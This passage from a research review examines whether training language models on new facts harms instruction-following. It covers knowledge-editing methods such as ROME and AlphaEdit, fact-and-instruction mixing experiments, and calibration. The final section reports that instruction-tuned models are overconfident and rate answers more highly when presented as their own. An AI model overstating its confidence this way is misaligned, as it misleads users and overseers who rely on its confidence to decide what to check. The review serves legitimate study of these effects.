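Applying the penalty to the new factual answers barely helped with instruction-following, though the comparison is a little unfair because those answers contain only about a tenth as many tokens as the saved ones. The comparison with free text is cleaner because the researchers matched the number of tokens exactly, and instruction-following still declined almost four times as much with free text as with the saved answers. Whether the model matched full probabilities or simply trained on its old answers made little difference, and the choice of text it rehearsed mattered much more.

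Rehearsing the data set's answers led to a decline more than twice as large as rehearsing the model's answers to the same instructions. SmolLM3 accounted for the largest share of the difference, and its MMLU score dropped by 12 to 18 points. Some of the data set's answers contained stray formatting, but removing it did not restore the score, so the cause is unknown.

A penalty of this kind acts directly only on the text it covers and affects everything else through the shared weights. The benchmark questions were not among the 9,600 instructions, so the protection must have spread to them much as the terse habit had. It may not spread to every ability, because the benchmarks test roughly the same skills as the rehearsed instructions, and nobody checked safety behaviour, for example. But the experiment shows that these models could learn the new facts and keep their old behaviour. The models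 have only about 4 billion weights each and trained for just 300 steps, so much heavier training on facts could still cause conflicts that rehearsal doesn't prevent.

### How to edit a single fact

Fine-tuning on facts also teaches a style of answering, so it is a poor test of whether the facts themselves damage instruction-following. Knowledge editing avoids this problem by calculating a small change to the weights that should alter one fact and nothing else.

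A well-known editor is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. To make a model believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it proceeds as follows:

1. The experiment that scrambles and restores a model's internal activity identifies a feed-forward layer in the middle of the network that matters for recalling facts.
2. The model reads a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and the editor records the key k that this layer computes at the last token of the name.
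3. Gradient descent finds a value v, the layer output at that token that would make the model answer "Rome".
4. The editor changes the layer's second weight matrix, W, so that k now produces v.

In the simplified form that *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* gives, the new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit always succeeds at this layer. The term "rank-one" means that the change consists of one column of numbers multiplied by one row. For any other key q, the output changes by

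(W′ − W) q = (v − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k)

If the overlap k · q between the edited key k and the Louvre's key q is a tenth of k · k, the edit also adds a tenth of the correction to the layer's output for the Louvre. Interference depends on overlap in the same way in the associative-memory account of forgetting. The full version of ROME reduces this interference by adjusting k to avoid directions that many keys share.

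Later editors handle many facts at once and try to protect the rest. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, give the standard objective. The editor looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

Here K₁ holds the keys of the new edits and E the corrections they need. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and K₀ holds a sample of keys for knowledge that should stay the same. The first term makes the new edits work, and the other two penalise side effects.

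AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the last penalty with a stricter rule. It works out which directions the keys in K₀ use and removes those directions from the change. In symbols, it multiplies Δ by a projection matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, so that

(W + ΔP) K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's output for the preserved keys stays exactly the same. If all the preserved keys lay in a flat plane in three-dimensional space, for example, AlphaEdit could only use the direction at right angles to the plane. Real keys use almost every direction a little, so AlphaEdit sets a threshold and treats any direction below it as free.

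That threshold undermines the guarantee. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the default setting removes only a few dozen directions out of thousands, and that switching the projection off barely changed the results. AlphaEdit also penalises large changes to the weights, and the strength of that penalty had a far larger effect. A stricter threshold protected other facts better, but more edits failed because the removed directions also carried information about the fact being edited. This would be expected if old and new facts overlap too much for a projection to separate them. Yang and colleagues were promoting their own editor, but here they compared AlphaEdit with altered versions of itself, which leaves less room for bias.

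### What thousands of edits do to a model

The usual tests of an editing method check whether the model gives the new fact, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to a few unrelated questions stay the same. A model can pass these tests and be otherwise useless. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits in a row with five combinations of model and editing method. Three of the five edited models fell to chance level on MMLU, although every edit still counted as a success and the check on unrelated answers looked normal.

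Accuracy in mathematics can collapse even sooner. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited a reasoning model with 8 billion weights. After 10 edits with ROME, its average accuracy on mathematics tests had dropped by 2.7 points, and after 100 edits it was close to zero. MEND, an editor that uses a second network to calculate the changes, reduced accuracy to zero within 10 edits. AlphaEdit caused almost no loss after 100 edits, but it did disturb other facts. Over a full sequence of edits, the model's score on unrelated questions fell from 15.5 to 8.0.

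AlphaEdit also breaks down eventually, though it is unclear after how many edits. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan confirmed that about 99% of edits to Llama 3 8B succeed after 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. By then, the model's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1, and its score on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no questions, from over 0.8 to under 0.1. The test that comes closest to measuring instruction-following is XSTest, which checks that a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful. The model's score on it fell sharply after about 5,000 edits.

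At 5,000 edits, the success rate was 48–49% in all four models tested. In this study, an edit succeeds if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so a model with random outputs would score about 50%. But by 10,000 edits, the success rate of one older model, GPT-J, was back at 98%. Another 5,000 edits are very unlikely to have repaired a ruined model, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact of the evaluation. The edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, but a fault in the published code could be the cause.

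Ren, Song and colleagues propose a general reason for such collapses. The activity in a layer varies a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Suppose an edit shifts the activity by c along a direction in which it normally varies by s. The relative change is then

R = |c| / s

In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, s is more than 100 million times larger in the most variable direction than in the least variable one. The same shift can therefore be negligible relative to normal activity in the most variable direction but enormous in the least variable one. If T edits all push in the same direction, R also grows by a factor of T.

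The theory does not establish that a large R causes harm, because later layers may not use a direction that normally has almost no variation. With ROME, larger R went with worse scores on unrelated questions (rank correlation −0.91). But R and ROME's damage both increase as edits accumulate, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. With AlphaEdit, R and these scores were essentially uncorrelated (0.03).

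Gentler editing can do damage that ordinary benchmarks miss. Anand made 1,000 edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with cautiously tuned LoRA, and MMLU accuracy did not change. Anand then gave the model passages that contradicted its memory of unedited facts and measured how strongly it favored its own answer over the passage's. After the edits, this preference varied 36% less from fact to fact, so the model had become less selective about which passages to follow. It also became worse at choosing which answers to withhold. A random weight change of the same size had almost none of these effects, so the harm depended on the direction of the change as well as its size.

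Much of the evidence against existing editors comes from researchers introducing a new one. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that every rival method collapsed within 100 to 200 edits when the new knowledge came as long passages. Their own method stayed within 1–2% of the original model on most tasks after 500 edits. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) treats AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit as representative of mainstream editors, but their success rates differed widely when Yang and colleagues compared them on Llama 3 8B. RLEdit had a success rate of 24% and UltraEdit 52%, while AlphaEdit and the team's own FisherEdit both exceeded 99%.

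Two leading editors may barely work, but unsuitable settings could produce the same result. The results for LoRA suggest how much settings may matter. In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), its accuracy on medical facts was close to zero after 50 to 100 edits, whereas Anand's cautious version of LoRA left general knowledge intact after 1,000. The results from Anand and from Suresh and Hariharan deserve more weight than the others because neither study was designed to promote an editor.

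### Do edits survive further training?

If shared weights let new facts damage old abilities, later training should also be able to damage the new facts. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested this mainly on GPT-2 XL, an old model with 48 layers. They used several editing methods to change 50 facts that the model had known firmly. They then removed any training examples related to the edits and fine-tuned the edited models in four ways, including on film reviews and on instructions.

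The model lost many more edited facts than pre-trained ones during fine-tuning. After editing, it retained about 80% of a comparison group of 100 pre-trained facts, and fine-tuning hardly lowered this figure. Facts inserted with ROME were particularly fragile, but they survived better than the other methods' edits when the model was fine-tuned on other facts written in the same format as the edits.

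How well edits survived also depended on which layers were trained afterwards. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only five neighbouring layers at a time, the model lost most edits if those layers were centred on the edited layer. When they trained only the layers after the fortieth, the model kept edited facts as well as it kept pre-trained ones. So the edits disappeared mainly because later training changed the weights that held them. Pre-trained facts survived equally well whichever layers were trained, perhaps because the model stores them in more than one place, as Hochman and colleagues found for most facts, while an edit is stored in only one.

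*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning also removed edits from larger models, GPT-J and Llama 2. It suggests that AlphaEdit's edits are easy to lose because later training can freely change the directions that hold them. Fine-tuning all the weights usually removed more edits than LoRA did. Fine-tuning on unrelated data even made some failed edits start to work, which suggests that the model had stored those facts but could not access them.

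### Does an edited model know the new fact?

Editing may not store facts in the way that training does. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that editors mostly create a shortcut from a name to an answer. In their example, an edit changes the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it often gives the same answer when the prompt ends in "is not".

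They tested nine editors on four data sets, with 2,000 edits each. The table gives the results for MEMIT, a successor to ROME, on Llama 3 8B.

| Data set | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% |

On Wiki-Counterfact, no editor made this model give the new answer to more than about 8% of the negated prompts, so Liu, Xu and colleagues overstate their results when they write that all the editors collapse on all four data sets. The study also gives no results for an unedited model. If the original Llama often completes "is not" with the same answer it gives after "is", the failure is a general weakness with negation and has little to do with editing.

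In a second test, the edited models had to judge whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Multi-Counterfact, the model gave the new answer to 93% of the direct questions but judged only 37% of the new statements correctly. Since all these statements should now be true, random guessing would get half of them right. The model may still have relied on the old fact when the question took a different form.

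Reasoning models show a similar conflict. Ren, Song and colleagues describe cases in which an edited model produced the right next word but then reasoned back to the outdated fact. In other cases, the model made up a plausible explanation to keep its reasoning consistent. An edit therefore seems to change one way the model reaches an answer and leave others unchanged, so a high success rate for edits is weak evidence that the model has learned the fact.

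### From editing back to ordinary training

Editing does provide clear evidence that different abilities depend on the same weights. A model's mathematical ability collapses after 100 edits with ROME, which changes a single matrix in the middle of the network. ROME does not train the model on a new style of answer, so imitating such a style cannot explain the collapse. The edits, though intended only to change facts, must have disturbed weights the model also uses for mathematics.

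Ordinary training may do much less harm than editing. An editor forces one layer to produce a chosen output and protects at most a sample of other keys. If an edit damages mathematics, the procedure does not measure the damage, and the next edit starts from the damaged model. In ordinary training, if the data include some mathematics, such damage raises the training error, and the next steps help to correct it.

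Results from gentler methods support this. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) embeds new facts in stories and trains the model to reason with them. Over five successive batches, recall of earlier facts declined only modestly, and the edited models showed no loss on MMLU. The paper tests its own method, so its results need the same caution as those for other new editors. InstructReplay provides further support, since its models learned from 9,600 questions and lost only a few points on instruction-following. The collapse of heavily edited models is therefore a poor guide to how much instruction-following a model will lose when it learns facts in the usual way.

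## Does training on facts and instructions together avoid the conflict?

Most of the damage described so far came from training on facts and instructions one after the other. Training on both at once tests more directly whether the two goals conflict. If one set of weights cannot serve both goals, a model trained on a mixture should still do badly at one of them.

### Biographies of invented people

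Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, ran this comparison with 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, field of study, employer and place of work. Each also had a six-sentence biography that gave the attributes in a fixed order, and six questions about them, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"

The study compared two ways of training small GPT-2-style models from scratch. Mixed training combined everyone's biography with questions and answers about half of the people. Sequential training used all the biographies first, then the questions and answers about that half. The models were then tested on questions about the other half, whose details had appeared only in biographies.

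The mixed-training model answered 86.6% of the test questions correctly, and the sequential model answered 9.7%. More than half of the sequential model's correct answers were dates of birth, which always came directly after the name. Yet this model could recite the biographies almost perfectly and had learned nearly all the answers about the first half of the people. A sequential model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, did no better on the test questions.

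Allen-Zhu and Li rule out catastrophic interference as the main cause, because accuracy improved only slightly when they taught the questions with LoRA, which leaves the original weights frozen. Stating the same facts in several ways during the first stage helped more.

| Biographies of each person | Accuracy after sequential training |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, with different wording but the same order | 41% |
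| Five, with the same wording but shuffled sentences | 70% |
| Five, with different wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

To find out why, they tested how early in a biography a simple classifier could read each attribute from the model's internal activity. With one biography per person, it could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned which employer follows a certain date, city and university, which a question doesn't supply. With five varied biographies, the classifier could identify nearly every attribute as soon as the model had read the person's name. The sequential model therefore failed because it had stored the facts, before seeing any questions, in a way that it couldn't access from the person's name alone.

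Mixed training worked even with one biography per person, but questions made up 80% of the entries, and a larger share of questions gave better results. By comparison, only about 2% of the first Llama model's training text came from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The model in the experiment also learned the answers to its practice questions first and only later connected them with the biographies. So the experiment shows that one network can learn both facts and how to answer questions about them, but not that a realistic mixture would be enough. Answering short questions is also a very small part of following instructions.

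### Why does mixing help?

In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with three pre-trained models: Llama 3.2 3B, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 4B. They fine-tuned each model on biographies of 10,000 invented people and questions about 5,000 of them. On questions about the other 5,000, models given mixed training scored more than 38 points higher than models trained in two stages. Both groups had stored the biographies and learned the training questions, so the gap came from how well they retrieved the stored facts.

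Their explanation is that mixed training leads the model to represent a fact in the same way whether it appears in a biography or a question. They used cosine similarity to compare the model's internal states just before it gave an attribute in each format. For people's jobs, the two states were similar enough for reliable recall in 76% of cases after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. However, they measured similarity only along certain directions, and they chose these partly because the states diverged along them when recall failed. This choice produces some of the link between similarity and recall.

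A second measure does not have this problem. They trained a simple readout to predict answers from the model's state when it reads a question, then applied the same readout to its state when it reads a biography. The share of stored facts lost between the two formats is

(A_bio − A_question) / A_bio

where A is the readout's accuracy in each format. If the readout got 90% right from biographies and 30% from questions, for example, two-thirds of the stored facts would be out of reach. In Llama, this share was high for every attribute after two-stage training and low after mixed training.

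The researchers also looked for conflict during training. For each fact, they calculated the direction in which the internal state would have to move to reduce the error on the biography, and the direction that would reduce the error on the question. A cosine near 1 between these directions means that learning from one format helps with the other. For facts that the mixed model recalled correctly, the cosine stayed between about 0.8 and 1 throughout training. In two-stage training, the directions diverged sharply during the biography stage, and the cosine stayed below 0.7 during the question stage.

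Mixed training seems to work because the two formats share weights. Weights that both formats changed substantially made up only about 9% of those relevant to recall, but they accounted for over 59% of the model's performance. This fits the associative-memory account of forgetting, in which overlap is harmful when similar keys need different answers. A biography and a question about the same person need the same answer, so a change that helps with one should help with the other.

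These models had at most 4 billion parameters, and the invented facts did not contradict anything the models had already learned. The evidence for shared representations is also mostly correlational, since the researchers did not change the internal states to see whether recall changed.

### Learning to answer before learning the facts

The biography experiments compare mixing with learning the facts first, but a developer could also teach question-answering first. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, using Llama 2 and real Wikipedia articles about 2023. The models did not already know most of the articles' contents. They were tested on questions about 256 film articles, and another 1,720 articles came with practice questions.

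| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Test articles only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All articles and practice questions, mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Practice questions mixed with their articles, then test articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |

Starting with a round of practice questions alone raised the smaller model's best score further, to 48.1%. The standard order, articles and then questions, did much worse, and forgetting did not explain the gap. When Jiang and colleagues kept the test articles in the question stage to prevent forgetting, the model scored 30.2%, almost the same as without them.

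"Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners" concludes that a model should learn how people ask for knowledge before it learns the knowledge. The comparison with full mixing doesn't prove this, because the best recipe also trains on the test articles last, in a separate stage. A cleaner test varied only whether each practice question came before or after its own article. When the model saw all three repetitions of a question together, it scored 38.2% with the questions first and 27.2% with them last. The order mattered much less when the model cycled through all the material three times, with scores of 45.9% and 43.2%.

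Training on facts disrupted question-answering in these experiments. After several passes over raw articles, the models had trouble keeping to the question-and-answer format, so Jiang and colleagues added 64 question-and-answer pairs to the article-only training. When a model was trained on the practice questions and then on their articles, its accuracy on those questions fell from almost 100% to 30%. Mixing the questions and articles together fixed this. Replaying a little instruction data also protected instruction-following in the InstructReplay experiments.

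### Is retrieval a separate skill?

Jiang and colleagues' models may have learned how to retrieve facts, or practice with questions may have helped them store new facts more firmly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated these explanations in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. They first taught two copies of Pythia-410M the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. One copy saw only statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other also saw the facts in four other forms, such as "Capital of A: B" and a question with its answer. Both copies then received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

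| Prompt about a new capital | First trained on statements only | First trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |

Both copies had learned the new facts about equally well as statements, so the large differences between them must come from the earlier training. The statement-only copy still scored zero on the third prompt after training on the new facts for four times as long. Learning 1,000 facts as plain statements did not erase the other copy's ability to retrieve facts when given that prompt.

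The skill also did not depend on the facts used to teach it. The model scored 63.9% on the third prompt after practising with the wrong capitals, and 90.0% after practising with currencies. But the skill was narrow. The third prompt differs from one of the practised forms only by a hyphen at the start, and results on prompts with less familiar wording improved little or got worse.

Unlike Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, Jang and colleagues also changed the internal state directly. In the statement-only copy, they replaced the state just before the answer to the third prompt with the state produced by "The capital of X is". This raised accuracy from zero to 96.3%. The opposite replacement cut accuracy on the statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. A state taken from a different fact worked almost as well as one from the same fact, so part of what controls retrieval does not depend on the fact being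 retrieved.

Changing the model's state during learning had a lasting effect. While the model learned new capitals from ordinary statements, the researchers shifted its state towards the one that another form of prompt would produce. The model later reached 94.3% accuracy on the prompt "The capital of X:" without further intervention, compared with 10.0% after random shifts.

This is the best evidence that early training on questions can make facts learned later easier to use. The effect may be smaller in models with broader pre-training. Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered 60.3% of the hyphenated prompts before any change to its internal state, presumably because it had seen similar lists.

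### When facts are not worth storing

Mixing facts and instructions in training cannot increase the network's capacity. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with ordinary web text and tested them by having them complete sentences. They found that a model may learn almost none of the facts if the biographies make up too small a share of the mixture. Poor phrasing does not explain this, because they varied the wording and sentence order each time.

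A model with 70 million weights learned almost nothing about 320,000 people when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Its accuracy began to climb steadily only when that share exceeded 30%. A model with 410 million weights, trained on biographies of about 1.28 million people, still had close to zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the text, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Model size had a similar effect. With the mixture fixed, accuracy stayed near zero until the model passed a certain size, then rose quickly to over 60%.

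More training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, the smaller model trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of them. It could learn them when their share was larger, so its failure was not simply due to its size.

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating the model as if it had a fixed budget of storage, which training spends wherever it reduces the total error most. Suppose biographies make up a share r of the data, and each fact accounts for a fraction p of the biography data. Storing one more unit of information about these facts then reduces the error by r × p. The error on web text falls with model capacity M roughly as C + A·M^(−α), where A, C and α are constants, so each further unit of capacity is worth less than the last. The facts become worth storing when

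r × p > (1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

The left side is the same for every fact in the set, so they all become worth storing at about the same point, which is why accuracy jumps. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in web text, so it gains less from storing more of them and can learn rarer facts.

The rule implies that a model may learn more facts if developers remove some of them from the training data, because each remaining person then appears more often in the same share of the data. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of the 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-weight model's accuracy on the full set rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was still near zero.

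They also measured how often a fact must appear for models of different sizes to learn it. The required frequency was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the predicted exponent of 1.28. With the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

Here, facts compete with general text. Instructions would compete with facts in the same way if they made up enough of the training data, but their share is usually small. If 7% of the data became instructions and everything else shrank in proportion, each fact would appear 7% less often. By this rule, the model would lose only facts that were already close to the threshold.

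A trade-off between skills and facts can also come from the training signal, even when the network has enough capacity for both. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-weight model to imitate an instruction-tuned teacher's predictions during mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses carefully selected text. Compared with ordinary training on the same text, imitation improved reasoning but slowed the learning of facts. In a model trained from scratch on the same mixture, moderate imitation improved both.

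The difference seems to depend on which facts the model still had to learn. By mid-training, the model had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain about, but only 5% of those the teacher was least certain about. For the latter, imitating the teacher roughly halved how strongly training pushed the model towards the right answer. A combined method then used the teacher only for tokens where it was confident and ordinary training for the rest. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher, the average reasoning score was 71% higher than with ordinary training, and factual recall was only 1 point lower. The gap in recall disappeared after post-training, so these two abilities did not need to compete for the same weights.

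### Do the results carry over to real training?

In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) removed the separate stages. They turned web documents into instructions with answers, most of which were copied from the documents, and trained models with 1.8 billion weights only on these pairs. On MixEval, a benchmark that combines questions from several academic tests, these models scored 31.7% with one collection of text and 33.0% with a larger one. Models trained on the same number of tokens from the original documents scored 17.8% and 24.0%.

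A model can therefore gain a lot of knowledge from text containing only instructions and answers. But the models trained on documents never received instruction tuning, so the comparison does not show that learning both together is better than the usual two stages. The new data had also gone through a quality filter, and the test questions resembled the new data in format.

Developers already mix some instructions into earlier training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), including about 1% instruction examples can greatly reduce the instruction tuning a model needs later. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two training runs that branched from the same checkpoint. Adding 7% instruction data to the last 50,000 steps raised the MMLU score by about 7 points, though some of that gain may come from practice with exam-style questions rather than new knowledge. Because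 of this mixing, a published "base model" may already have been trained on a good deal of instruction data, which makes comparisons with its tuned version harder to interpret.

Early mixing may also make instruction-following more durable. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of 135 million and 1 billion weights with and without some of the data they would later use in post-training. After post-training, they fine-tuned the models on a new subject. In the runs that taught instructions and then chemistry or music, models with early exposure kept more of what they had learned from the instructions for the same progress on the new subject. The study measured this by prediction error on held-out instruction data, so we do not know how much better the models would have followed users' instructions.

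Feng and colleagues kept the total amount of post-training data fixed and moved some texts about music from post-training into pre-training. This made the model worse at predicting such texts at first, but better after later training on chemistry. The team's explanation comes from a simplified two-layer network. If the network is trained on the specialised data early, it forms features used only for this data, and later training on other subjects does not change them. Otherwise, post-training has to alter features that other tasks also need. One set of weights can thus develop partly separate storage for two abilities if it learns both together.

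Facts and question-answering seem to help each other when the practice questions ask for the kinds of facts the text contains. They are most likely to compete when a small model must learn many rare facts alongside a large amount of other text. The near-total failure of sequential training in the first biography experiment is a poor guide to well-known facts, which the web states in many different ways. It is more relevant to a company's internal documents, which may state a fact only once. Real models also seem to have similar thresholds. Gu and colleagues found that larger models in the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families could generally recall facts about less popular subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

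In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, a better training order helped the larger model about as much as the smaller one. Mixing practice questions with their articles before teaching the test articles beat the standard order by 15 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and by 16 in the 70-billion-parameter model, the largest trained in any of these experiments. The test consisted of short factual questions, so it remains unclear whether mixing works as well at that scale for longer and more demanding instructions.

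## Does instruction tuning make models overconfident?

A model's confidence is useful if it shows which answers need checking. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers a model gives with 70% confidence are right. An overconfident model is right less often than its confidence implies.

Researchers usually measure the mismatch with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight:

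ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are right. All ten fall in the same bin, where accuracy is 60%, so the ECE is 30 percentage points.

If the model had given all ten answers with 60% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which four were wrong. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p in an answer and the outcome o, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

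Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Lower scores are better. The ten answers score 0.33 at 90% confidence and 0.24 at 60%. A model with 90% confidence in the six right answers and 10% in the four wrong ones would score 0.01, although its ECE would be 10 points. Some studies also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

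Confidence can mean several things. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish the probability the network assigns to its answer, a statement such as "I am 80% sure", and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. These can conflict. Chatbot users see only the text, so accurate probabilities inside the network don't help them if the model writes every answer in the same certain tone.

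### Base models and their tuned versions

Early evidence of a problem came from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the charts. Few developers have published such comparisons since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. Most of the evidence therefore comes from smaller models with public weights.

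Base models tend to be well calibrated because of how developers train them. Imagine a group of questions that a model cannot tell apart, where the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If the model gives A a probability of p, its average training error is

−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

This is about 0.98 when p is 0.9 and reaches its minimum, about 0.67, when p is 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards 60%, the true frequency.

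A calibrated base model can still produce many false statements. If its training data contains no information about a person's birthday, it should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, and the date it writes will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, we should expect a base model to get at least about 20% wrong. A growing gap between confidence and accuracy therefore needs an explanation in terms of tuning, but false statements alone do not.

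Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) provide the clearest measurements of that gap in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Earlier studies had tested tuned models only in chat format, with the question in a user's turn and the answer in the assistant's, so the format might have caused the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero et al. therefore tested tuned models with and without the chat format, using a small and a large model from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured confidence from the probabilities of the options in MMLU questions. The table gives averages over the six models.

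| Model and prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 68.1% | 6.2 points | 0.153 |
| Tuned model, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3 points | 0.217 |
| Tuned model, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points | 0.232 |

Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 of ECE, so it accounts for about a sixth of the total increase in ECE.

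The effect varied widely between models. Without the chat format, tuning raised ECE by 2 points in the 70-billion-weight Llama model but by 32 points in the 4-billion-weight Gemma model. In chat format, the Gemma model answered 58% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 42 points, so it must have given nearly every answer a probability close to 100%. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but Gemma's Brier scores are too high for that method, so the figures seem to cover only the chosen answer.) As with the differences in forgetting, shared weights alone cannot explain such a large gap between models.

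### Confidence stated in words

Tuning has a less consistent effect on the confidence that models state. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Easy (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). Tuning raised ECE in all nine comparisons when they read confidence from probabilities, but lowered it in six of the nine when they had each model choose an answer and then state the chance that it was right.

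The Llama results show how that can happen.

| Test | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | Base | 82.2% | 49.2% | 33.0 points |
| ARC-Easy | Tuned | 82.2% | 90.4% | 8.5 points |
| CommonsenseQA | Base | 70.8% | 46.8% | 24.0 points |
| CommonsenseQA | Tuned | 75.9% | 91.1% | 15.9 points |
| MMLU | Base | 64.1% | 48.2% | 16.6 points |
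| MMLU | Tuned | 68.4% | 91.8% | 23.7 points |

The base model's stated confidence averaged just under 50% on every test, and the tuned model's averaged just over 90%. Neither varied much with the difficulty of the test. The tuned model's ECE was lower on the easier tests because its accuracy there was closer to 90%. Tuning raised stated confidence in all nine comparisons, but it did not always make the model overconfident. The tuned Qwen model, for example, answered 82.5% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly but stated an average confidence of 39%.

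Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence became less well calibrated after tuning in all six of their models. When the models gave a percentage, average ECE rose from 39 points in the base models to 55 in the tuned ones, and to 61 with the chat format. The two studies' results probably differ because Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the answer the model had chosen, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn. Three of those options are wrong, so a model that states high confidence in every option will score very badly.

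The tuned models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, because only one can be right. When the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, the total was between about 200% and 315%, depending on how they asked.

### More confidence in "my" answer

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each tuned model a question with one of the answers already filled in, either in the assistant's turn or in the user's message, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. The likelihoods for a question's options added up to about 135% to 243% when the options appeared as the user's answers, and to more when they appeared as the model's own. The researchers call this an ownership bias. The table shows the size of the difference on MMLU.

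| How the model gave its confidence | Confidence, six open models | ECE, six open models | Confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
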